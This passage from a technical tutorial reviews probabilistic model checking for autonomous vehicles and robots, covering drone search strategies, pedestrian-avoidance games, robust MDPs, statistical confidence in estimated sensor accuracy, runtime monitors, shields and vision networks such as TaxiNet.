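In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting with Human Operators*, Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) plan missions for an uncrewed aircraft that surveys a road network. A remote operator controls the aircraft, but it can make some decisions itself. The operator's workload, skill and fatigue affect the mission. The aircraft should finish quickly and avoid restricted zones, but the fastest route may pass through one.

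If the designers know how likely the operator is to make each decision, they can model these decisions as random and use an MDP. Otherwise, they need a stochastic game with the operator as a second player, because with an MDP they would be modeling the operator's decisions as if the aircraft made them.

An invented example shows the difference. The aircraft can fly a direct route in 10 minutes without entering a restricted zone. It can also fly for 4 minutes to a junction, where the operator chooses between a 2-minute leg through a restricted zone and an 8-minute leg around it.

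| How the model treats the operator | Minutes via the junction | Zone entries via the junction |
|---|---|---|
| As a partner | 6 | 0 |
| As chance, entering the zone with probability 0.7 | 7.8 | 0.7 |
| As an opponent | 12 | 1 |

In an MDP that left the operator's choice open, the aircraft would fly to the junction to save time, because the operator would be assumed to take the short leg. In the game, that route may take 12 minutes, so the aircraft flies direct.

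The two figures in the first row cannot be achieved together, because the 6-minute trip enters the zone. The engineer therefore has to analyse time and zone entries together, which gives a Pareto curve, as for an MDP with several objectives. If the operator's choices are modelled as random, the curve runs from 10 minutes with no zone entries to 7.8 minutes with an average of 0.7 entries. The game's guarantee is stronger, but it can be too pessimistic, since operators do not normally work against the mission.

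### A quadrotor that searches for objects

Researchers in Glasgow and St Andrews modelled a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, that searches a laboratory floor for objects, carries them to a depot and has to return to base to recharge. *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, by Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues (2018), presented the first strategies for choosing its route. A longer version, *Collaborative Models for Autonomous Systems Controller Synthesis*, by Fraser, Giaquinta and colleagues, describes a detailed flight simulator and uses it to test one of the strategies.

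The fault probabilities for the first PRISM model came from 2,000 runs of the simulator. A system fault occurred at start-up with probability 0.0484, a rotor fault with probability 0.0335 and a gripper fault with probability 0.0105. The modellers had put these faults into the simulator, so the figures do not measure how often a real quadrotor fails.

In this first model, the quadrotor follows a fixed search pattern on a grid of 7 by 4 cells, each half a metre wide. The model leaves open only how long the quadrotor's actions take, within limits from the simulator. PRISM computed the minimum and maximum of each quantity over these durations, and the simulated results fell between them. Two objects can be placed on the grid in 378 ways. Fraser and colleagues solved a model of about 200,000 states for each placement and averaged the results.

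They then let the strategy decide when to recharge, to minimise the expected mission time. Across six layouts, this time fell from 212–292 units to 84–178, and the probability of success rose from about 0.95 to 0.97–0.99. The best strategies recharge when the quadrotor is near its base, not when the battery is low. However, the objects have fixed positions in each model, so a strategy can time its recharging using knowledge that a real quadrotor would not have.

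This problem becomes worse once the strategy also controls the route, because it would fly straight to the objects. Giaquinta and colleagues first tried a POMDP, but PRISM's prototype for POMDPs could not handle models of the size they needed. They found a way to use an MDP instead. If every cell is equally likely to hold an object and the camera never misses one, the probability of finding an object in an unsearched cell is

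objects still to find / cells still to search

With one object in 16 cells, for example, each unsearched cell has a 1/10 probability of containing the object after the quadrotor has found six cells empty. Bayes' rule gives the same value, so the belief depends only on how many objects are left and which cells the quadrotor has searched. The model can store this information as part of a visible state. But the number of possible sets of searched cells doubles with every extra cell, so the models soon become very large.

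| Grid | Objects | States | Minimum expected time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 1 | 403,298 | 24.0 | 1.2 s |
| 5 by 4 | 1 | 5.3 million | 29.2 | 15 s |
| 6 by 4 | 1 | 64.5 million | 34.3 | 197 s |
| 6 by 4 | 2 | 149.7 million | 53.9 | 5,140 s |

The conference paper gives 514.5 seconds for the last model but the same number of states, so one of the two times may be a misprint.

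More choices made the models larger still. When the quadrotor could switch its sensors to low power, the model for one object on the 4 by 4 grid grew by a factor of 68, to 27.6 million states, and the expected time fell from 24.0 to 20.5. A simple rule of using low power over cells already searched and on the way back to base did equally well. The largest model, in which two aircraft searched a 5 by 4 grid and either could wait at the base, had 1.22 billion states and took more than ten hours to solve.

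To find these strategies, the researchers gave every action a fixed duration. They could have used a stochastic game to keep the durations uncertain while the strategy chose the route, but they report that software for such games could not handle models of this size.

### Flying the computed strategy in the simulator

Fraser and colleagues tested a strategy for a quadrotor searching for three objects on a 5 by 5 grid. For this test, they changed the MDP so that the quadrotor could miss objects. During a simulated flight, the controller rounds the position and battery level to the nearest state of the MDP and looks up the action in a table. Keeping only the states that the strategy can reach reduced the table from about 400 million entries to about 4,000.

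The simulator includes faults that this MDP omits, and these faults can put the quadrotor in a state that is not in the table. This happened in 332 of 4,000 flights. Such a flight counts as a failure under one version of the controller, while another version returns to the fixed search pattern.

| | Fixed pattern | Computed strategy | Computed strategy, then fixed pattern if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
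| Success, as published | 69.7% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Average mission time | 178.4 s | 139.1 s | 139.1 s |
| Missed objects | 24.85% | 34.0% | 28.9% |
| Rotor faults | 3.33% | 2.65% | 2.88% |

The last success rate is probably wrong. The published failure rates for that version add up to 32.8 per cent, which leaves 67.2 per cent for success. Of the 332 flights that changed to the fixed pattern, 47 per cent succeeded, which would add 3.9 points to the 63.3 per cent and give the same figure.

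With this correction, the computed strategy cuts the mission time by 22 per cent and lowers the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. This result is reasonable because the query minimised only the mission time. An engineer could instead minimise the time subject to a minimum probability of success, and Fraser and colleagues suggest queries with several objectives as future work. They also note that they compared their strategy only with a simple search pattern, so a better conventional search might reduce the advantage.

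The researchers also divided a 10 by 10 grid into four quarters and used mirrored copies of the 5 by 5 strategy. The measured average mission time was 381 seconds, compared with 532 seconds for a spiral search. This may not be the shortest possible average, because the best strategy for each quarter need not be the best for the whole area.

### A robot that shares a pavement with a person

A pedestrian is harder to model than a fixed object because the probabilities have to describe human behaviour. *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) took these probabilities from a model learned in earlier experiments, in which people walked along a virtual pavement. The walkers tried to follow the path, avoid obstacles and collect litter.

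The learned model gives each possible movement a score for each aim, based on the distance and direction of the nearest waypoint, obstacle or piece of litter. It also gives a weight to each aim. A weighted sum then produces a total score q for turning left, going straight and turning right. A formula called softmax converts these scores into probabilities:

probability of movement i = exp(q_i/τ) / [sum over all movements j of exp(q_j/τ)]

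The temperature τ controls how variable the person's behaviour is. If three moves had scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, for example, the person would choose them with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 at τ = 0.075. At τ = 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, so the person would hardly distinguish between good and bad moves.

The scores do not always determine the probabilities. If two obstacles are equally near, the data do not show which one influences the person. Junges and colleagues let an opponent make this choice, which turns the problem into a game between the robot and the unknown part of human behaviour. This opponent, unlike the one in the aircraft example, decides only the cases that the learned model does not determine. A strategy that meets a requirement in the game therefore meets it however those cases turn out.

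The person can face in eight directions, and the robot in four. In each turn, the robot either moves one cell forward or rotates by 90 degrees, and then the person moves. A state records both positions and directions, whose turn it is, and which waypoints, obstacles and pieces of litter remain. The robot and the person collide if they are in the same cell. The model checker computes the maximum probability that the robot reaches the other side without a collision, with or without a limit on the number of steps. In one version of the model, the person ignores the robot, and in another, the person treats it as a stationary obstacle.

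On an 8 by 8 grid, Junges and colleagues compared strategies by their probability of arriving safely within 10 steps and within 30. One strategy achieves 92 per cent within 10 steps and 93 per cent within 30, while another achieves 90 and 99 per cent. Accepting a probability two percentage points lower for the 10-step limit therefore reduces the probability of failing within 30 steps from 7 to 1 per cent. These figures come from a simpler MDP in which a fixed rule decides between equally near objects, so they do not cover other ways people might choose.

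The full games took much longer to solve. Game models on the 8 by 8 grid had 2.5 million to 16 million states. PRISM-games, the version of PRISM for stochastic games, took 270 to 4,800 seconds to check them with its symbolic engine. The model for an 11 by 11 grid had 74 million states and took 70 hours to check. The symbolic engine could not output a strategy, and the engine that could took up to 200 hours just to build that model. PRISM-games built the largest game, with 3.1 billion states, within 30 seconds, but Junges and colleagues do not report a time for solving it.

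Model checking the learned behaviour also revealed several problems. The modelled people walk in wavy lines and have a substantial probability of leaving the grid, because the scores do not account for its edges. On a 20 by 20 grid, most of them need more than 30 steps to cross. The model rewards them for reaching waypoints but does not penalise them for walking in circles. It also has no memory, so a person's earlier movements do not influence the next one.

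Junges and colleagues consider it quite likely that some of this behaviour contradicts what the original experiments observed. A robot that avoids these modelled people 99 per cent of the time may do worse among real people, who walk differently, or better if they try to avoid it. Junges and colleagues report no trial with a physical robot that could settle this. Checking the behaviour model before planning with it is still useful, because it reveals faults that an average prediction error could hide.

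### Robots in working offices

Lacerda and colleagues tested their planner in a simulated building and on robots that worked in a real office for long periods. Their MDP represents the floor as a topological map rather than a grid. The map's nodes are places that matter for the task, such as doors and desks, and its edges are the routes between them. The robot's actions are to travel along an edge or carry out a task at a node. A separate navigation program handles the steering.

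For each edge, statistical models of the building predict the probability that the robot gets through and the expected travel time at a given time of day. A robot that works in the same building for months can learn how often a door is open, or how long it usually waits for someone to open it.

These predictions can change which route is best. Suppose a corridor takes 40 seconds per attempt, while a detour takes 60 seconds and always works. If 95 per cent of attempts succeed in the early morning, the corridor takes an average of 40/0.95, or about 42 seconds. If only half succeed at lunchtime, it takes an average of 80 seconds, so the detour is better. This assumes that the attempts are independent, as with the Long route in the two-route example.

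The tasks are co-safe LTL formulas, and the planner ranks its objectives as described earlier. It can calculate the overall probability of success, where the robot may be when it finishes, and the expected time spent on a task that eventually fails. Other software can use these predictions to schedule the robot's next job or to detect that a trip is going unusually badly.

Many robot planners make a plan without probabilities and replace it when something unexpected happens. Lacerda and colleagues acknowledge that this scales better but argue that it cannot provide the performance guarantees needed for safe and robust use. Their own guarantees depend on the predictions for the edges, which combine the effects of people, doors and steering errors in one number. The planner therefore does not need to model each person, but it also cannot choose how closely the robot passes someone in a corridor.

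### What kept the models small enough

The four studies with detailed models handle hidden information and motion in different ways.

| Study | What the robot cannot see | How the model deals with it | Positions in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cizelj and Belta | its own position | uses its commands and readings as the state | paths surrounded by discs |
| Fraser and colleagues | the objects | records which cells it has searched | half-metre cells |
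| Junges and colleagues | what the person will do next | uses learned probabilities and an opponent | grid cells |
| Lacerda and colleagues | whether a route is passable | uses a predicted success rate | places on a map |

The first two solutions represent beliefs in a simple form. The history of a six-stage trip determines the vehicle's belief about its position, and the set of searched cells determines the quadrotor's belief about the objects. The first method would fail on a much longer trip because there would be too many histories. The second would fail if the camera sometimes missed an object, because a searched cell could still contain one, and the probability in each cell would depend on how often the quadrotor had looked there.

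The models also contain few moving hazards. The Dubins vehicle and the quadrotor face only fixed hazards or none, and the pavement has one pedestrian, whom the robot always sees. Adding a second pedestrian to the 8 by 8 grid, with eight possible directions, would multiply the number of states by up to 512. The office robots work among many people, but their model includes only those people's effect on travel.

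The sizes of these models are not directly comparable. The quadrotor's largest model has over a billion states for 20 cells, because it records which cells have been searched. The Dubins model has 20,000 states and follows continuous paths, but only for six stages.

### What rounding does to a guarantee

A grid treats all positions within a cell as the same, which can produce large errors. Suppose a vehicle starts in the middle of a lane half a metre wide. Each step, it moves half a metre forward and drifts 10 centimetres left. After three steps it is 30 centimetres from the middle and has left the lane. If the model rounds each new position to the centre of the nearest cell, the drift disappears every time, and the computed probability of leaving the lane is 0 for any number of steps.

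Another common approach is to assume that the vehicle is equally likely to be anywhere in its cell. Under this assumption, it leaves the lane with probability 0.2 in each step. The calculated probability of having left the lane is 0.2 after one step, when the true probability is 0, and 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49 after three steps, when the true probability is 1. The result is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound.

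Interval iteration does not bound the error from approximating a continuous vehicle with a grid. It can prove that the probability of staying safe on the grid lies between 0.9899 and 0.9901, but the probability for the continuous vehicle may still be much lower. The quadrotor and pedestrian studies do not bound this error either, so their computed optima apply only to the grid.

Collisions have the same problem. If a person walks diagonally past a robot in a neighbouring cell, the two never share a cell, and the model records no collision. But with half-metre cells, their centres pass within 35 centimetres, and they may well touch. An engineer can also count being in neighbouring cells as a collision, but this makes narrow passages appear impassable.

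Cizelj and Belta's discs give a real guarantee because they cover every path that is consistent with the readings. A game can also give one by letting an opponent choose the vehicle's position within its cell, much as game-based abstraction does for hidden states. In the lane example, the opponent would put the vehicle at the left edge, so the guaranteed probability of staying in the lane would be 0 after one step, which is a valid bound but not a useful one. Cells of 10 centimetres would represent the drift exactly, but they would multiply the number of positions by 25 for the vehicle and by another 25 for each pedestrian.

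An engineer can also bound the error in each step. If the model's probabilities for the next cell are wrong by a total of at most δ, wherever the vehicle is in its current cell, the engineer can match a run of the model with a run of the continuous vehicle so that they diverge in any step with probability at most δ. The computed probability over k steps is therefore wrong by at most k × δ. With δ = 0.01, a computed safety probability of 0.99 over 30 steps guarantees only that the true probability is at least 0.69. For the rounded lane model, δ is 1, because a vehicle near the left edge always leaves a cell that it never leaves in the model.

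Engineers can also use the grid only to find a strategy and then test it in a continuous simulator, as Fraser and colleagues did. The strategy leaves no choices open, so the simulated flights give an ordinary statistical estimate of its success rate. With 4,000 flights, a success rate of 63.3 per cent has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The grid's rounding errors may have led to a poor strategy, but they do not distort this estimate of its success rate in the simulator.

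## When the model's probabilities are estimates

A proof about a model applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. Rounding positions to a grid introduces error. Estimating the model's probabilities does too, and a small error in an estimate can change the result a great deal.

Suppose the two-lane vehicle looks until one reading leads by two, then crosses in the lane that seems free. If each reading is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the vehicle crashes with probability

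(1 − q)² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

An engineer who assumes independent readings with q = 0.9 computes a crash risk of 1.2 per cent, but the true risk depends on how the real sensor behaves.

| Real sensor | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Correct with probability 0.95 | 0.3% |
| Correct with probability 0.9 | 1.2% |
| Correct with probability 0.8 | 5.9% |
| Correct with probability 0.9, but the second reading repeats any error in the first | 10% |

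Doubling the error rate from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a crash almost five times as likely. An engineer can allow for this by giving the model a range of accuracies instead of a single one. However, a range does not help with repeated errors, because the accuracy in the last row is exactly what the engineer assumed.

### Planning for the worst probabilities

An **interval MDP** gives each transition a lowest and a highest probability. It is a special case of a **robust MDP**, in which the transition probabilities can be any in a given "uncertainty set". *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the analysis as a game. The agent chooses an action, and an imaginary opponent called nature then picks the probabilities in the set that are worst for the agent. If the true probabilities are in the set, the agent does at least as well as it does in the game.

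The Bellman equation for the minimum expected cost gains an inner step for nature:

c(s) = min over actions a of [cost(s, a) + max over P in U(s, a) of (sum over states s′ of P(s′) × c(s′))]

Here U(s, a) is the set of distributions that nature may use after action a in state s. In the two-route example, suppose Long succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.85. Nature picks 0.6, so the expected cost c of always taking Long satisfies c = 5 + 0.4 × c, which gives 8.33 instead of the earlier 6.67.

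When the probabilities are given as intervals, the inner step only needs to sort the outcomes from worst to best. Suppose an action leads to the goal with probability 0.7 to 0.9, back to the start with probability 0.05 to 0.2, and to a crash with probability 0.02 to 0.15. The inner step first gives each outcome its lowest probability, which uses 0.77 and leaves 0.23. It then raises the worst outcome, the crash, to its limit of 0.15, and adds the remaining 0.1 to the next worst, the return to the start. The worst-case probabilities are therefore 0.7 for the goal, 0.15 for the start and 0.15 for a crash. If a vehicle repeats this action until it reaches the goal or crashes, its worst-case probability x of reaching the goal satisfies x = 0.7 + 0.15x, so x is about 0.82.

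Suilen and colleagues require each interval to be exactly 0 or to start above 0, so that the graph search can use a fixed set of possible transitions. If the interval for Long started at 0, nature could make every attempt fail, and the worst-case cost would be infinite. PRISM and Storm both support basic model checking of interval MDPs.

### Independent choices

The equation works because nature chooses separately for each state and action, a condition called **rectangularity**. Real uncertainties are often linked. Suppose a trip has two exposed stretches of road, and a steady west wind causes a crash with probability 0.1 on the first and 0.01 on the second. An east wind swaps these probabilities. In either wind, the crash risk for the whole trip is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99, or 10.9 per cent. A rectangular set lets the wind change direction between the stretches, which raises the worst-case risk to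 19 per cent. This is a valid upper bound, but it could lead an engineer to reject an acceptable route.

Suilen and colleagues report that, for discounted rewards, even evaluating a given strategy is NP-hard without rectangularity, while it takes polynomial time for convex rectangular sets. A separate introduction, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), shows that rectangular sets are the only ones for which a Bellman equation works whatever the rewards, starting distribution and discount factor.

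A weaker version of the condition lets the probabilities for different actions in the same state depend on each other, but keeps different states independent. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that weaker conditions make the results less pessimistic but the problems harder to solve. Under the weaker version, it also matters whether nature sees the agent's action before picking the probabilities. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, a single unknown probability affects two actions in opposite ways. The agent can guarantee an expected reward of 75 if nature picks the probability without seeing the action, but only 55 if nature sees the action first.

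### One controller for many hidden worlds

When the state is also hidden, uncertain probabilities make the belief uncertain. If the two-lane sensor's accuracy is between 0.8 and 0.95, the belief that the left lane is blocked after a lead of two "left" readings ranges from 0.941 to 0.997. A finite-state controller avoids this problem because it doesn't use a belief. The rule "cross at a lead of two" only requires counting readings, and its worst-case crash risk is 5.9 per cent.

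Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, search for good controllers when the transition probabilities are given as intervals. Their program computes a controller for one POMDP that the intervals allow, finds the allowed POMDP in which that controller does worst, and uses that POMDP to train the next controller. Once the controller is fixed, only the transition probabilities can still vary, so the robust Bellman equation gives the exact worst-case cost. On four benchmarks, the controllers matched or outperformed those of an earlier method for robust POMDPs.

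Rectangular sets are pessimistic here too. With a single fixed accuracy between 0.8 and 0.95, the two-lane controller needs at most 2.94 looks on average. If the accuracy can change before each look, the worst-case average rises to 3.08. This happens when the accuracy is 0.95 whenever the wrong reading leads, which makes the next reading likely to cancel that lead, and 0.8 otherwise. The difference is much larger for an obstacle that stands still in an unknown place, because a rectangular set would let it move at every step.

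For such cases, *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) uses a finite list of POMDPs, one of which is the true model throughout a run. In a small example, a robot must cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three places. The robot cannot see its own position, only whether the obstacle is in its row, and wind sometimes pushes it south. A controller designed for one of the three places hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the other two cases. The paper's controller, which has two memory states, has at most about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the obstacle in each of the three cases.

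The method alternates between using PAYNT to find the model in which the current controller does worst and making small changes to the controller's probabilities that improve its result in that model. PAYNT saves time by treating models together wherever an action has the same effect in them. On a larger obstacle problem with about 12,000 models, the worst-case rewards were as follows, where higher is better.

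| How the controller was computed | Worst of ten sample models | Worst of all models |
|---|---|---|
| For each of the ten separately, keeping the most robust | −180 | −284 |
| For the ten together, as if equally likely | −173 | −230 |
| For the worst case among the ten | −149 | −220 |
| For the worst case among all models | not reported | −206 |

The largest problem had about 131,000 models. Within a time limit, using every model does not always give a better result. On a problem with 1,600 models, using ten of them for an hour gave a better worst case over the full set than using all 1,600 for the same time.

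*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) replaces the small changes with a neural network that learns from simulated trips. The method extracts a controller from the network, uses PAYNT to find the model on which that controller performs worst, and adds that model to the training set. The paper reports better results than existing solvers on problems with many states. With either method, the worst-case guarantee assumes that the true model is on the list.

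### From readings to a range of risks

Suppose 90 of 100 independent test readings from the two-lane sensor are correct. The exact binomial method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.824 to 0.951 for the sensor's accuracy. If the accuracy were 0.824, such a test would produce 90 or more correct readings 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were 0.951, the test would produce 90 or fewer with the same probability.

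A more accurate sensor always makes this strategy safer, so the crash risk is highest at the least accurate end of the interval and lowest at the most accurate end.

| Correct readings | 95% interval for the accuracy | Crash risk at a lead of two |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 0.824 to 0.951 | 0.3% to 4.4% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.880 to 0.918 | 0.8% to 1.8% |
| 9,000 of 10,000 | 0.894 to 0.906 | 1.1% to 1.4% |

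The 95 per cent refers to repeated tests, not to crossings. If many engineers each ran such a test, at least 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true accuracy, and the crash-risk ranges calculated from those intervals would contain the true crash risk. Only the lower end of the accuracy interval matters for safety, so the engineer can claim with 97.5 per cent confidence that the crash risk is at most 4.4 per cent. The same confidence applies to the worst-case risks of other strategies, even if the engineer chooses the strategy after seeing the data.

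Programs that learn models from data often use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which is simpler but gives wider intervals. For n readings and an error probability α, the interval extends

√(ln(2/α) / (2n))

on either side of the observed rate. For 90 correct readings out of 100, this gives 0.76 to 1, and the crash risk could be as high as 8.7 per cent.

When a model contains many estimated probabilities, each estimate needs a higher confidence level to keep the overall confidence high. If 20 independent tests each give a 95 per cent confidence interval, the probability that all 20 intervals are correct may be as low as 0.95^20, or about 0.36. Raising each interval's confidence level to 99.75 per cent guarantees at least 95 per cent overall. With 100 observations per test, this widens the margin given by Hoeffding's inequality from 0.136 to 0.183.

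### What better intervals leave out

**Correlated errors.** Suppose the lens is dirty on one trip in ten, and every reading on such a trip repeats the first. The sensor is still right 90 per cent of the time, so testing single readings would not detect the problem. At a lead of two, the crash risk is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0122, or 2.1 per cent. At a lead of three, it is 1.1 per cent instead of the 0.14 per cent that the original model gives, and no lead can bring it below 1 per cent. Image classifiers are prone to correlated errors because two pictures of the same scene are nearly identical inputs.

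The engineer can add the state of the lens to the model as another hidden fact. If every reading is "left", the probability that the left lane is blocked then reaches 0.986 after three readings but falls to 0.952 after 20, because so many identical readings suggest a dirty lens.

**Changing conditions.** Now suppose the accuracy is 0.95 on clear days and 0.7 in fog, and one trip in five is foggy. The average is again 0.9, but the crash risk is 0.3 per cent on clear days and 15.5 per cent in fog, or 3.3 per cent overall. With 10,000 readings from a random mix of days, the interval method would put the risk between 1.1 and 1.4 per cent. More data narrows the interval, but it still excludes the actual risk because the model uses the same accuracy for clear and foggy days.

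If the engineer has weather records, the model can include a probability for each kind of day. For example, Suilen and colleagues ask how likely a drone is to fly safely on a random day. The answer depends on whether the drone can see the weather before it chooses a strategy or needs a single strategy for all weather. Programs can sample possible days and give a statistical guarantee for the next day, if that day comes from the same distribution.

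**Missing hazards.** A hazard that the model omits, such as a cyclist, has probability 0 in every MDP in the uncertainty set. An engineer can allow for such hazards by assuming that every encounter with one ends in a crash and adding the probability of an encounter per trip to the crash risk. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that this probability is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trips without an encounter.

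A similar problem arises when the model omits a reading that the vehicle can receive. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) assumes that designers specify a controller's actions only for observations that are possible in the original model. A vehicle that receives any other reading has no instruction to follow, just as the simulated quadrotor had none when it left its table of states.

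A single crossing at a lead of two is safe with probability 81/82, or about 0.988, but the probability that 100 independent crossings are all safe is only 0.29. If the sensor's accuracy can lie anywhere in the interval estimated from 100 test readings, that probability could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.77. For all 100 crossings to be safe with probability 0.99, the risk per crossing must be at most about 1 in 10,000. This requires a lead of five if the accuracy is 0.9. A lead of six is enough even if the accuracy is 0.824, but with the 0.9 sensor it raises the expected cost per crossing to 9.5, from 4.44 at a lead of two. If the lens is dirty on one trip in ten, no lead would be enough.

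### Monitoring the model during operation

A **runtime monitor** compares events during operation with the model's predictions, and raises an alarm or switches to a safer mode if they differ too much. The two-lane vehicle always looks at least twice, so it can compare the first two readings without knowing which lane is blocked. If the readings are independent, they disagree on 18 per cent of crossings at an accuracy of 0.9 and on 32 per cent at an accuracy of 0.8. If the second reading always copies the first, they never disagree.

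Suppose the monitor raises an alarm if there are fewer than 9 or more than 27 disagreements in a batch of 100 crossings. A sensor that works as modelled triggers a false alarm in just over 1 per cent of batches. If the sensor's accuracy has dropped to 0.8, the monitor detects the drop in about 83 per cent of batches, but by the end of a batch the vehicle would have crashed about six times on average. Collecting the readings while the vehicle is parked would be better, if the sensor works the same way when parked.

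The monitor is also likely to miss subtler faults. The first two readings disagree on 16 per cent of crossings in both the dirty-lens and the fog examples, and distinguishing that rate from 18 per cent takes well over 1,000 crossings. An alarm helps only if the vehicle has a safe fallback, such as stopping, and enough time to use it.

### Blocking unsafe actions

A **shield** is a program between the planner and the vehicle that blocks actions that are unsafe according to the model. Before the trip, a model checker computes the highest probability of staying safe after each possible action. During the trip, the shield lets an action through only if this probability is above a threshold. The planner can be anything, even an unverified neural network, because the shield checks its choices.

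For the two lanes, a shield with a threshold of 0.98 and an assumed accuracy of 0.9 permits crossing at a lead of two. If the real accuracy is 0.8, the shield still permits this, and the vehicle crashes 5.9 per cent of the time. A shield that uses the lower end of the interval, 0.824, calculates that crossing at a lead of two is safe with probability 0.956, so it waits for a lead of three, where the probability is 0.990. Using the lower end protects against a poor estimate of the accuracy, but not against errors caused by a dirty lens.

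The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the risks of many permitted actions can still add up. A stricter shield could use belief supports to permit only actions that are certain to be safe, but it would never let the two-lane vehicle cross. A shield also needs an alternative to every action it blocks. The two-lane vehicle can always look again, but some vehicles cannot wait.

### Barrier functions over beliefs

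*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) presents a method that continuously corrects a robot's movements instead of blocking individual actions. It uses a **barrier function**, which measures how far the robot is from danger and is negative inside the unsafe region. A rule limits how fast this value may fall as it nears 0, so a robot that knows its position never enters the region.

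The robot does not know its position, so it keeps thousands of guesses, called particles, and moves each one according to the model. After each measurement, it copies the particles that fit the reading and drops those that don't. A safety filter then changes the planned movement as little as possible while keeping enough of the particles safe.

**Conformal prediction** gives the number of particles the filter must protect. If the N particles and the true state are independent draws from the same distribution, the true state is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of them all from safest to least safe. To keep the true state safe with probability at least 1 − δ, the filter must therefore protect the safest (N + 1) × (1 − δ) particles, rounded up. With 8,000 particles and δ = 0.01, it must protect 7,921 and can ignore the other 79.

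A separate controller moves the robot to places where it can learn its position. Vahs and colleagues simulated 100 trips in each of two settings. In the first, a robot moving along a line gets its best measurements at the edge of the unsafe region. In the second, a robot moving on a plane measures its distance from an antenna.

| Controller | Line: stayed safe | Line: safe and reached the goal | Antenna: stayed safe | Antenna: safe and reached the goal |
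|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| Without the safety filter | 3% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| Without information gathering | 100% | 51% | 98% | 5% |
| Tree search (CPFT-DPW, short time step) | 79% | 56% | 99% | 0% |

The tree search had a different objective, a high reward subject to a limit on expected cost, so the comparison with it is not entirely fair. The other rows show more clearly that the robot needs both parts. Even after 100 safe trips out of 100, the crash risk could be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

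The safety filter can also trap the robot. In one simulation, the robot had two likely positions after bumping into a wall, and the filter blocked the direct way to the goal because many particles would have crossed the unsafe region. The robot stood still until time ran out. Vahs and colleagues added a monitor that makes the robot change direction if it has learned nothing for a second. This freed the robot, but they do not prove that it always will.

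The method also ran on a platform that floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness. The platform had no cameras, so it had to find its position by bumping into walls. The filter ran 50 times a second with 8,000 particles, and the platform passed through a narrow corridor and reached its goal. These runs show that the method is fast enough for real hardware, but there were too few to estimate a failure rate.

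The guarantee of 1 − δ covers only the time between two measurements. Over M measurements it becomes (1 − δ)^M. In a simulation similar to the hardware test, Vahs and colleagues set δ to 0.1 because the robot would not move otherwise. With five measurements a second for ten seconds, the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent, although the robot stayed safe in up to 97 per cent of trips. Guaranteeing 99 per cent over 50 measurements would take δ = 1 − 0.99^(1/50), or about 0.0002, and at least 5,000 particles. The published formula mistakenly uses the permitted risk, 0.01, in place of 0.99, which would guarantee only a 1 per cent probability of safety.

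The proof also assumes that the filter can always find a suitable movement, that a new measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one, and that the particles are independent draws from the true belief. This last assumption holds only approximately, and only if the models of the robot and its sensors are right. Conformal prediction calibrates the filter against the particles, not against measured positions of the real robot. If a thruster is weaker than in the model, all 8,000 particles share the same error, and the real robot may be somewhere with no particles nearby.

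## When a neural network reads the sensors

The two-lane vehicle has a sensor with two possible readings, each correct with probability 0.9. A vehicle with a camera receives an image instead, and a neural network turns the image into an estimate such as "the left lane is blocked". A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels consists of 216,000 numbers. A POMDP with a separate observation for every possible image would be far too large to solve, and nobody knows how probable each image is in each state. The network's errors also depend on the scene, and low sun or a wet road can cause many errors in a row.

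One way to account for a neural network that reads the sensors is to replace it in the model with its measured error rates. The other is to include the network itself, which has so far been done only with very small networks.

### Replacing the network with its error rates

TaxiNet is an experimental 24-layer network for steering aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is heading. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues studied a Boeing system that steers by these estimates. They computed the probabilities that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line and that it turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

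They sorted positions into five classes, from far left to far right, and headings into three. They then compared the network's output with the truth on 11,108 images to build a **confusion matrix**, which counts how often the network assigns each class to images from each true class. The counts for heading give these probabilities.

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Images |
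|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 | 7,035 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 | 1,972 |

These probabilities take the place of the camera and the network. In each step, the model draws an estimate of the aircraft's position and one of its heading, the controller uses them to choose a turn, and a simple model of the aircraft gives its next position and heading. The controller follows fixed rules, so the whole system is a Markov chain. Its size depends on the number of classes, not the number of neurons. PRISM analyses a horizon of 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds.

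The chain shows how wrong estimates lead to wrong steering. An aircraft that is on the line and heading straight should keep going straight, but in the model it does so with probability only 0.614. It turns right with probability 0.266, mostly because the network misclassifies a straight heading as a left one.

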